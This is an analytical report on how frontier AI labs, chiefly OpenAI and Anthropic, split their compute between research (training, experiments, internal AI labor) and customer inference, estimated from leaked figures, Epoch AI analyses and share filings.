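# How frontier AI labs divide their compute among training, experiments, internal AI labor and customers

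## The uses of a lab's compute and how outsiders estimate the split

Frontier AI labs build the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies, while Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) belong to Google, Meta and SpaceX. All of them depend on large stocks of specialized chips, whose capacity to do calculations is called *compute*. Labs use compute to train new models, test research ideas and serve customers, and they seldom disclose how much goes to each. The split matters for estimating how much of a lab's compute would go to running the AIs that do research if AI research became largely automated in the near future.

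Labs already plan around that prospect. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders on November 2, 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Eight days later, in another amendment to its share filing, the company announced that it had met the definition, based on what it expects from future models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets "closing the loop", meaning the use of AI to improve AI, as the company's core business plan. *Takeoff* is a period in which AI greatly speeds up AI research, so that capabilities grow much faster than before. During takeoff, a lab could expand its research by moving chips away from customers, which this report calls *diversion*. How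 much research could grow this way depends on how the lab divides its chips now.

### What the chips do

The best-known use is the *final training run*, which produces the released version of a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and money behind AI, estimates that the final run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

Researchers run many trials before they commit to a run of that size. *Experiment compute* is the compute used to test ideas, for instance by training two small models on different mixes of text and code to see which learns faster. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining on a podcast that a lab wants to be sure its algorithm is right before it bets on an expensive run. The category also includes models that are never released, which can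 be large. Meta trained its unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s.

Counting experiments as well as final runs can reverse a comparison between models. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 when experiments are included, because the company's research and development (R&D) compute bill was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

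The remaining uses all involve *inference*, which means running a trained model to produce output. Labs use it to make *synthetic data*. For example, a model attempts thousands of algebra problems, and its correct solutions are used to train the next model. Labs also run models as *internal AI labor* to do research and engineering work inside the lab, such as having a coding agent look for a bug in a training program overnight. *Customer inference* serves people and companies outside the lab, whether or not they pay, as when ChatGPT drafts a cover letter for a student on a free account. Everything except customer inference counts here as *research compute*.

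These uses are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the model toward whatever scored well. Most of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. A chip generating candidate solutions to a programming problem does much the same work whether the solutions go to a customer or are used in training. The common division of compute into "training" and "inference" therefore leaves a large activity that could be counted as either, so it is safer to classify compute by who receives the output.

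Even that test needs records that outsiders lack. A lab engineer who asks the company's model to fix code may share servers with a customer making the same request, and only the lab's internal records could separate the two. Whole data centers can also be used for more than one purpose. In a passage of its share filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX describes training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus II while selling Anthropic access to capacity across Colossus and Colossus II. When a lab does report categories, it may not define them. OpenAI's leaked 2024 figures list "training" and "research" compute separately, but nobody outside knows how the company distinguishes the two, so Epoch AI adds them together.

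### Counting chips of different speeds

Chips vary in speed, so analysts convert chip counts to *H100-equivalents* (H100e). One H100e is a quantity of chips with the same rated 8-bit speed as one Nvidia H100, where "8-bit" refers to the short number format the chip uses for arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts that speed at 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about 0.66 H100e. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53. No chip sustains its rated speed in practice.

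Outsiders reach an H100e figure from reported spending, from disclosed power capacity or from company filings.

Much of the spending data began as leaks. The 2024 figures for OpenAI come from documents that investors saw in September of that year and that journalists then obtained, so they rest on projections for the final quarter. The company's audited 2025 accounts became public through Ed Zitron's reporting, which the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. To turn dollars into chips, Epoch AI divides:

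H100e = yearly spending ÷ (price of one H100e for an hour × 8,760 hours in a year)

At the end of 2024, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year. One H100e costs about $17,100 a year at $1.95 an hour, so that spending would pay for a little over 209,000 H100e.

The estimate requires judgment only in its two inputs, the annual spending rate and the hourly price of compute. The spending rate on December 31, 2024 has to be inferred from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Smooth growth between the two years would imply a rate of about $4 billion, but Epoch AI uses a lower figure because it suspects that much of the growth came late in 2025. The price is also a guess. One-year rentals of H100s had fallen to a little over $2 an hour during 2024, and Anthropic probably paid less because it had longer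 contracts and used cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. With these uncertainties included, Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000 H100e, so the top is about twice the bottom.

Power capacity is a more direct way to estimate a lab's compute, though among the frontier labs only OpenAI has published its own over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts to about 1.74 million H100e. The result depends on whether that figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling, and Epoch AI assigns a 90% probability to the equipment alone. The conversion also assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, with a lag of up to two quarters for installation. The mix matters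 because, on Epoch AI's wattages, a megawatt runs about 690 H100s but yields about 1,210 H100e if it powers GB200s.

OpenAI is also the only lab for which the power and spending methods can be checked against each other. For the end of 2025 they nearly agree, with 1.74 million H100e from power and 1.64 million from spending. For the end of 2024 the spending method gives 506,000, about a third more than the power method's 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power figure because it requires fewer assumptions, a preference that seems right.

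Filings with stock exchanges and regulators are the newest source. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, call such documents their best source so far. Anthropic's American filing lists its spending on "compute and infrastructure". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the figure for the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone. A supplier's filing can also show what a customer pays. SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI uses chip makers' reported sales to estimate how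 many chips each company owns, then makes an educated guess at the share that its AI lab gets.

The estimates for the end of 2025 therefore rest on evidence of very uneven quality.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's estimated chips, times a guessed share |
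| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of its rival's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's estimated chips, times a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | SpaceX's statements and filings about its sites |

Those power figures and total bills measure only the size of a whole fleet. To estimate how a lab divides its chips among uses, outsiders also need its spending by category. They then usually apply each category's share of spending to a count of the lab's chips. Epoch AI, for example, converts the half of OpenAI's 2025 compute spending that went to research into about 900,000 H100e. This works only if a dollar spent on research buys as much hardware as a dollar spent on serving customers.

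### Why dollars, chips and operations give different shares

Labs pay for chips by the hour, busy or idle, and even a busy chip reaches only part of its rated speed. Engineers measure this with *model FLOP utilization* (MFU), the fraction of the rated operations that go into the model's own calculations. Denain and Wu use it to work out what a training run costs:

cost = operations ÷ (rated operations per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

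Suppose a training run needs 10²⁵ operations, the low end of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It uses H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which rent for $2 an hour and are rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 25% utilization, the run takes 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. At 10%, the same run takes 28 million chip-hours and costs $56 million.

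Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, a discrepancy that suggests outsiders know little about this share. Experiments tend to lose more time than final runs to failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so they probably make up a smaller share of the computing operations a lab performs than of the money it spends. Epoch AI's H100e counts don't account for utilization, so an idle rented chip counts in full.

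Labs also pay different prices for hardware, so comparing their spending can give a misleading picture of their compute. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and pays no cloud company's profit margin on them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's cost per H100e-hour is under $1, less than half the cloud price of Nvidia chips. Spending can mislead even between labs that rent their chips. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, yet OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power capacity at the end of that year. Cheaper chips may explain part of the gap. Growth in Anthropic's fleet late in the year may explain more, since those chips add little to the year's total spending.

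A single lab can also pay different prices for similar compute. Anthropic attributed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 partly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year deals, according to the filing as quoted by Rijo. If Anthropic rented those chips mainly to keep up with customer demand, the share of its compute spending that went to serving customers would be larger than the share of its chips that served them.

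Accounting rules also distort the estimates when a company spreads a cost over several years. OpenAI's 2024 figures include $1 billion of research compute "amortized over multiple years", so only part of the real outlay appears in that year's accounts. Epoch AI assumes a two-year schedule and doubles the figure to $2 billion, which raises the total for research and training from $4 billion to $5 billion. A three-year schedule would raise the total to $6 billion. The leaked documents do not show which schedule is correct, and each choice changes the research share of OpenAI's compute that year by several percentage points.

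The largest accounting problem concerns *partner-hosted inference*, in which a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft serves a lab's models to customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. It regards itself as the principal in the sale, meaning the party that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. It also pays for the computing. Under its arrangement with Microsoft before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share, or $20, and Microsoft paid for the computing. Since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of revenue from the models that Microsoft hosts.

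Customer requests served on a partner's hardware are thus included in Anthropic's compute costs but not in OpenAI's. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting and thinks this choice may change its estimates by 10% to 25%. Partner-hosted inference was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. The Microsoft servers outside OpenAI's accounts may have equaled about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows for as much as half.

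If a lab devotes half of its own fleet to research, its research share is 50%. Counting partner servers equal to a quarter of that fleet, all of them serving customers, lowers the share to 40%, even though no chip has changed its task. Anyone who compares OpenAI's research share with Anthropic's should first correct for this. Even when the partner's servers are counted, the lab may have no operational control over them.

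## OpenAI: from mostly research to an even split

OpenAI spent roughly 70% to 75% of its compute budget on research in 2024 and about half in 2025. In early 2026, it projected that the research share would rise again to about two-thirds. These shares cover only the compute that OpenAI pays for, not the Microsoft servers that run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. More of OpenAI's finances have leaked than any other frontier lab's, so outsiders can check its split in several ways, though the results don't all agree.

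### 2024: about $5 billion of research compute

The documents that investors saw in September 2024 list OpenAI's compute costs for that year as $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference. Epoch AI assumes that the $1 billion is half of a two-year total. Doubling it brings training and research together to $5 billion out of $6.8 billion, or 74%. OpenAI owned hardly any chips in 2024, so this cloud bill covers nearly all the compute it used.

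The two-year guess affects the result only modestly. Using the $1 billion without adjustment gives $4 billion out of $5.8 billion, or 69%. A three-year schedule gives 77% and a four-year schedule 80%.

Doubling the figure also assumes that the whole $1 billion was for compute bought in 2024. A company that spreads costs over two years normally charges half of this year's purchases plus half of last year's. If OpenAI already did this in 2023 and bought a third as much research compute that year as in 2024, the $1 billion charge would imply 2024 purchases of $1.5 billion and a research share of 71%.

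OpenAI's audited accounts make the longest schedules look unlikely. They show $7.81 billion of research and development costs for 2024, according to the parts that the journalist Zitron published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. A four-year schedule implies $7 billion of research compute, which would leave only about $0.8 billion for researchers' salaries, their stock awards and all other research and development. This check works only if the accounts count research compute as a cost in the year OpenAI used it.

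The inference figure is less certain than the research figure. Epoch AI checked the $1.8 billion against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and found that it implied a plausible margin of around 50%. Later leaks put the margin lower. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin was 40% in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which summarizes a report by The Information. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product, which for OpenAI is mostly the cost of running its models. A 40% margin on $3.7 billion implies about $2.2 billion of inference spending, which lowers the research share to 69%. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites $2.4 billion for inference and hosting together, which gives a research share of 68%.

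Counting Microsoft's own servers, which ran OpenAI's models in products such as Copilot, would change research's share more. Epoch AI thinks these servers' cost in 2024 was significant but may have been smaller than OpenAI's own inference bill, because OpenAI's products reportedly brought in more revenue than Microsoft's equivalents. If both cost $1.8 billion, research would account for 58% of the combined compute. Research was therefore the larger use of OpenAI's compute in 2024 under any of these assumptions.

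### What the final training runs cost

Only about a tenth of that research compute went into the models that OpenAI released. The largest item was GPT-4.5, and its cost follows from three quantities:

cost = number of chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip. The general market rate is about $2. The chip count comes from a third-party estimate and from Epoch AI's study of satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.

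When a quantity is uncertain by a multiple, the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the low and high values. The midpoints here are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, which give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million.

The run would cost $130 million with all three inputs at the low end and $1.19 billion with all three at the high end. Both outcomes are improbable, because the ends are 10th and 90th percentiles and all three inputs would have to be off in the same direction. If the inputs vary independently, there is an 80% chance that the true cost lies between about $205 million and $750 million.

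For the other models released between spring 2024 and spring 2025, Epoch AI estimates the number of operations instead. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, every 10²⁵ operations cost about $22 million, which gives the following rough costs.

| Model | Epoch AI's range | Cost at the geometric midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Chips, days and price as above | $390 million |
| GPT-4o | 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations | $50 million |
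| Sora Turbo (video) | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations | $22 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations | $7 million |
| o1, o3 and related reasoning models | 1% to 30% of the base model's compute | Under $10 million |
| Other updates, mostly of GPT-4o | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o's compute | About $5 million |

The total is a little under $500 million, or about 10% of $5 billion. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, so the reasoning models probably cost more than the table shows, but even at a fifth of the assumed utilization they would add less than $50 million. Under harsher assumptions, with GPT-4.5 at $750 million and both GPT-4o and Sora Turbo at the top of their ranges, these three models would cost about $1.1 billion, still less than a quarter of research compute.

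The leaked documents do not break down the remaining $4.5 billion or so. It must have paid for experiments, failed and unreleased models, synthetic data and whatever OpenAI's staff ran internally. Final training runs also use a minority of research compute at the Chinese companies that have disclosed figures.

A change in training methods helps explain why experiments took so much compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in *post-training*, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods that could cut the pretraining needed to reach a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million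 of post-training could match that model's performance with $20 million of pretraining by spending the same $2 million on the new post-training methods.

The saving applied only to the final run. Researchers needed many trials and a large supply of suitable tasks to learn how to use the new methods. Trials also take more compute on bigger models, because researchers have to run the model through its practice tasks repeatedly. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, under pressure from rivals to release something soon, therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model, which became GPT-5.

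### 2025: about $16 billion, split roughly in half

OpenAI's reported cloud compute spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Its fleet grew faster, from about 384,000 to 1.74 million H100e by Epoch AI's power-based estimate. Spending grew more slowly partly because each year's total includes the early months, when the fleet was smaller. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute by the end of 2025.

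Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that research and inference each took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. OpenAI kept 33% of its $13.1 billion in revenue after paying to run its models, so Sevilla and colleagues infer that inference cost about $8.8 billion. Subtracting this from total compute spending of $16.3 billion leaves $7.5 billion, or 46%, for research.

Starting from research gives a slightly different answer. Leaked projections pointed to about $9 billion of research compute in 2025, or 55% of the $16.3 billion total. But the $9 billion and the $8.8 billion add up to $17.8 billion, so at least one of them is too high or the total is too low. Sevilla and colleagues add a little more uncertainty by assuming an inference share of 40% when they divide OpenAI's staff costs between research and operations. Overall, the evidence suggests that research received roughly half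 of the compute, give or take perhaps ten percentage points. Counting Microsoft's servers as well could lower the research share to about 40%.

Multiplying these shares by the chip estimates gives about 280,000 H100e for research at the end of 2024 (74% of OpenAI's fleet) and about 100,000 for customers. A year later, an even split would have given each about 870,000. Research compute roughly tripled, while customer inference grew more than eightfold. The calculation applies each year's average split to the chips OpenAI had at year-end, so it probably understates the customers' share by then.

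### Where the leaked accounts and bills conflict

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 list $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The costs included $19.18 billion for research and development, $7.5 billion for cost of revenue, $5.73 billion for sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion for administration. The widely quoted net loss of $38.5 billion is a poor guide to compute spending because it includes a very large non-cash charge from OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

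None of these lines shows compute spending separately. The closest figure is OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which totaled $17.2 billion in 2025. Of that, $10.59 billion fell under research and development, $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, and most of the rest under sales and marketing. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* calculates that Microsoft received 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and 55% of its research and development spending.

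If all the money bought compute, 62% of it went to research, but some of the money probably didn't buy compute. OpenAI reportedly owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue, or about $2.6 billion in 2025, and companies normally book such payments as a cost of revenue. Removing $2.6 billion from the Microsoft total raises the research share to 73%. OpenAI also rented chips from other cloud companies, and if those chips mainly served ChatGPT users, the research share of the whole fleet would be lower.

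Combining the two kinds of evidence seems more reliable than using either alone. Adding the $10.59 billion of research payments to the $8.8 billion of inference implied by the margin gives $19.4 billion, of which research is 55%. That total is well above the reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending. Microsoft credits may account for some of the gap, because audited costs would include compute that OpenAI paid for with credits, which a tally of cash spending would miss. A report on the accounts by the Chinese news agency 财联社, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), cites a person familiar with the matter who puts OpenAI's 2025 loss at $8 billion after removing stock pay, Microsoft computing credits and other non-cash items.

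Zitron's earlier article, *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, reported quarterly bills for inference on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. These figures, from a separate leak, are far higher than the other estimates and much harder to reconcile with them.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference cost in the investor documents | $1.8 billion | No figure |
| Inference cost implied by the adjusted gross margin | $2.2 billion | $8.8 billion |
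| Audited cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Cost of revenue paid to Microsoft | No figure | $6.05 billion |
| Azure inference bills | $3.77 billion | $8.67 billion in nine months |

The Azure bills for the first nine months of 2025 exceed both the audited cost of revenue for the full year and the roughly $6.6 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft that year for everything other than research and development. So either OpenAI booked at least $2 billion of Azure "inference" as research and development, or the two sets of documents measure different things. If the fourth-quarter bill only matched the third, the Azure bills would total $12.3 billion for the year. If all of that served customers, less than 30% of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have gone to research, compared with 62% in the audited accounts.

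The most likely explanation is that the Azure documents classify compute by the type of computation the chips ran. A cloud company might bill the generation of reinforcement-learning attempts and synthetic data as inference, while OpenAI's accountants count the same work as research and development.

The cost of serving free users is another possible explanation, but it fits less well. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI books this cost under sales and marketing because it treats free access as advertising. That could explain why inference looks low in the cost of revenue, but it cannot explain the Azure gap, since Microsoft received only $527 million of the sales and marketing money. If the cost were booked there, free ChatGPT would have to run mostly on other companies' servers.

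The Azure documents may also be incomplete. Zitron used the revenue-share payments to Microsoft that they list to calculate that OpenAI had earned at least $2.27 billion in the first half of 2025. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's First Half Results* that OpenAI had told its shareholders $4.3 billion. Zitron could not see how the company would reach $13 billion for the year, but the audited accounts he later obtained show that it did. The payments in the documents evidently cover only part of OpenAI's revenue. This doesn't prove the inference bills wrong, but the audited accounts deserve more weight because auditors checked them and the Financial Times verified them, while Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment on the Azure figures.

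The Azure bills are more useful for their trend. They rose every quarter, from $547 million in early 2024 to $3.65 billion in the third quarter of 2025, nearly a sevenfold increase in a year and a half. Research spending did not grow nearly that fast by any estimate.

### Why customers took a larger share

OpenAI's spending on research compute grew by 50% to 110% from 2024 to 2025, depending on which of the figures above is used. The cost of running its models quadrupled, according to The Decoder, which fits the margin figures, since four times $2.2 billion is $8.8 billion. Running models therefore took up a larger share of the compute budget, even though research spending also grew.

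Demand drove most of the increase. Revenue more than tripled in 2025, and ChatGPT had about 910 million weekly users by early 2026. Demand for ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services exceeded what the company had planned for, so it bought extra capacity at short notice and at higher prices.

Because of those prices, the customer share rose more in dollars than in chips. OpenAI had aimed for a 46% gross margin in 2025. At that margin, inference would have cost about $7.1 billion for the same revenue, $1.7 billion less than OpenAI actually spent. Expensive chips and heavier use both contributed to the overrun, but outsiders cannot tell how much each added.

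Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion for paying users. Free users therefore accounted for 40% to 50% of inference spending. Growth in free use raises compute costs long before it adds much revenue, and OpenAI only began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026.

New products mattered less, including Sora 2, an app for making short videos, even though video is costly to generate. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that users made about 330 million videos with it in 2025. At OpenAI's list prices, minus an assumed profit margin, these would have cost around $250 million to generate, less than 3% of the year's inference spending.

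Financing also favored customer compute over research compute. At a 33% margin, each dollar spent on inference came with about $1.50 of revenue, so on average customer compute paid for itself. Research compute brings in no revenue of its own in the year it is used. After paying for inference, OpenAI had about $4.3 billion left from its 2025 revenue, well below even the lowest estimate of what it spent on research compute. Investors supplied the difference, along with most of the money for salaries and marketing.

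The research share of OpenAI's compute fell even though its researchers were still short of chips. In Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, further post-training would have required either more trials than OpenAI had the compute or time to run, or training data it lacked. On several occasions, OpenAI moved chips between research and serving customers to cope with a surge.

### 2026 and the projections to 2030

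OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 total. In forecasts that leaked early in the year, most of the new money goes to research. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder. Through 2030, it expected to spend nearly $440 billion on training, or 66% of the $665 billion that The Information reported OpenAI would spend on training and running its AI.

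For 2026 alone, training would take $32 billion out of $50 billion, or 64%. The revenue forecast gives a similar result. OpenAI expected $30 billion of revenue in 2026 and gross margins of at least 52% from then on, which implies at most $14.4 billion of inference and a training share of 69% or more. If the margin stayed at 33%, inference would cost $20 billion and training would still take 62%. These estimates all assume that OpenAI actually spends $32 billion on training.

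There is a technical reason to expect a larger training budget. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that post-training was growing so fast from a small base that it would soon use about as much compute as pretraining. After that, further increases in post-training would enlarge the whole run, and GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. However, the leaked forecasts don't define "training". If they leave out some experiments or internal AI labor, the planned share for all research is higher than two-thirds.

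OpenAI's forecasts have also been unreliable so far. Early in 2025 the company expected to burn about $8 billion of cash in 2026. By the autumn it expected $17 billion, and by early 2026 $25 billion. Its projections of compute spending have varied too. An earlier set, reported by The Information, had OpenAI spending about $235 billion to train and run its models from 2025 through 2028. In February 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* relayed a CNBC report that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending through 2030, less than the roughly $665 billion in The Information's report. Months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments.

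OpenAI's results for 2026 so far don't include a breakdown of compute. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was almost three times as high as a year earlier. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second. With $10 billion of revenue, operating costs must have been about $21 billion for the quarter, more than 60% of the total for all of 2025. That is more than enough to cover the $12.5 billion of compute per quarter that a $50 billion year would require.

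Customer demand has probably matched or exceeded the plan. If first-quarter revenue was $5 billion to $6 billion, in line with monthly revenue at the end of 2025, and the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $32 billion, slightly above the forecast. The Straits Times also attributes part of the recent growth to aggressive price cuts, which increase the computing needed per dollar of revenue unless the cost of running the models has fallen just as fast. The revenue estimate and the price cuts both suggest that customer inference is at least as large as OpenAI budgeted, so a research share of two-thirds would require training to have grown as steeply as planned.

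A public share filing might settle how OpenAI divides its compute, but OpenAI hasn't made one. It confidentially submitted a draft to the American regulator in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In September, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quoted Altman calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the new target.

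Until then, private investors have to fund much of the planned research. OpenAI forecasts spending $65 billion on training alone in 2027, more than the roughly $62 billion it expects in revenue. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI recently cut its current fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had expected. If investors remain hesitant, OpenAI will have more trouble paying for the training half of its plan than for customer inference, which brings in revenue as it grows.

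## Anthropic: reported splits and what its share filing shows

Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on research in 2025, according to a reconstruction from leaked figures, and probably around 70% in the first half of 2026, judging from press accounts of its share filing. Its research share seems to have risen even though its revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier, whereas OpenAI's research share fell in 2025 as more people used its products. The 2026 figure for Anthropic depends on how the company books the cost of serving customers. Based on one outside estimate of its profit margin, research could be a little under half of the compute budget.

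### 2025: $6.8 billion, about three-fifths for research

The 2025 split rests on figures that The Information reported near the end of that year. Anthropic expected $4.5 billion of revenue and, on "optimistic" projections, a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Its gross margin was 40%, and it spent $4.1 billion on training its models. Epoch AI derives the rest of the accounts from these numbers:

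total costs = $4.5 billion + $5.2 billion = $9.7 billion

inference = $4.5 billion × (1 − 0.40) = $2.7 billion

staff and everything else = $9.7 billion − $4.1 billion − $2.7 billion = $2.9 billion

Research therefore took $4.1 billion of the $6.8 billion spent on compute, or 60%. The Information separately reported that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which equals the sum of the two compute items. The match supports these figures, but less than it would if they came from different outlets, since they may all trace back to the same internal documents.

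The inference figure is easier to question because nobody reported it directly. Cost of revenue can include more than chips. Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their cut of sales. If it booked that money as a cost of revenue, inference was closer to $2.3 billion and research took 64% of compute. If it instead booked the cost of free users' chats as marketing, inference was higher than $2.7 billion. If the margin were off by five percentage points either way, the research share would change by only about two.

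Epoch AI also assumes that the $4.1 billion for "training" covers all research compute, including experiments and internal AI labor. If it doesn't, the estimated research share is too low. But training and inference together account for the whole reported cloud bill, so a large category is unlikely to be missing.

The total of $9.7 billion is probably too low. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) relays a Reuters account of a draft prospectus showing a $42 billion loss for 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. The remaining $8 billion loss is well above the projected $5.2 billion. Some of the difference may be depreciation or stock pay that the projection left out. A higher total would make compute a smaller part of Anthropic's costs but not change how the compute was split. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative", which seems fair for the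 total but a little harsh for the split.

### What the filing reports

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public, appeared on October 26, 2026. A week later, Anthropic added unaudited third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It revised the document again in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17.

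The filing's main measure of compute is a single expense called "compute and infrastructure", which covers both research and customers. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, reports that this expense was $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $18.808 billion over the first nine months, up from $4.381 billion in the same months of 2025. Most of the quarterly figures below come from subtracting one reporting period from another. The compute figure for the last quarter of 2025 is instead the leaked $6.8 billion for the year minus the $4.381 billion for the first nine months.

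| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.68 | No figure |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | About $2.4 billion | $0.84 | No figure |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | $1.7 billion loss |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $1.0 billion profit |
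| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | $0.6 billion loss |

The inferred figure for late 2025 falls between those for the periods before and after it, so the filing supports the leaked total for that year. Over a longer period, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, tracks the company's spending from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown more slowly, by about threefold a year.

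*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic presents revenue per dollar of compute as a ratio it wants to improve. The compute expense includes spending beyond customer requests, as Sacra points out, so the ratio is not a profit margin on serving customers. It would rise if Anthropic cut its research, even if each request cost as much to serve as before.

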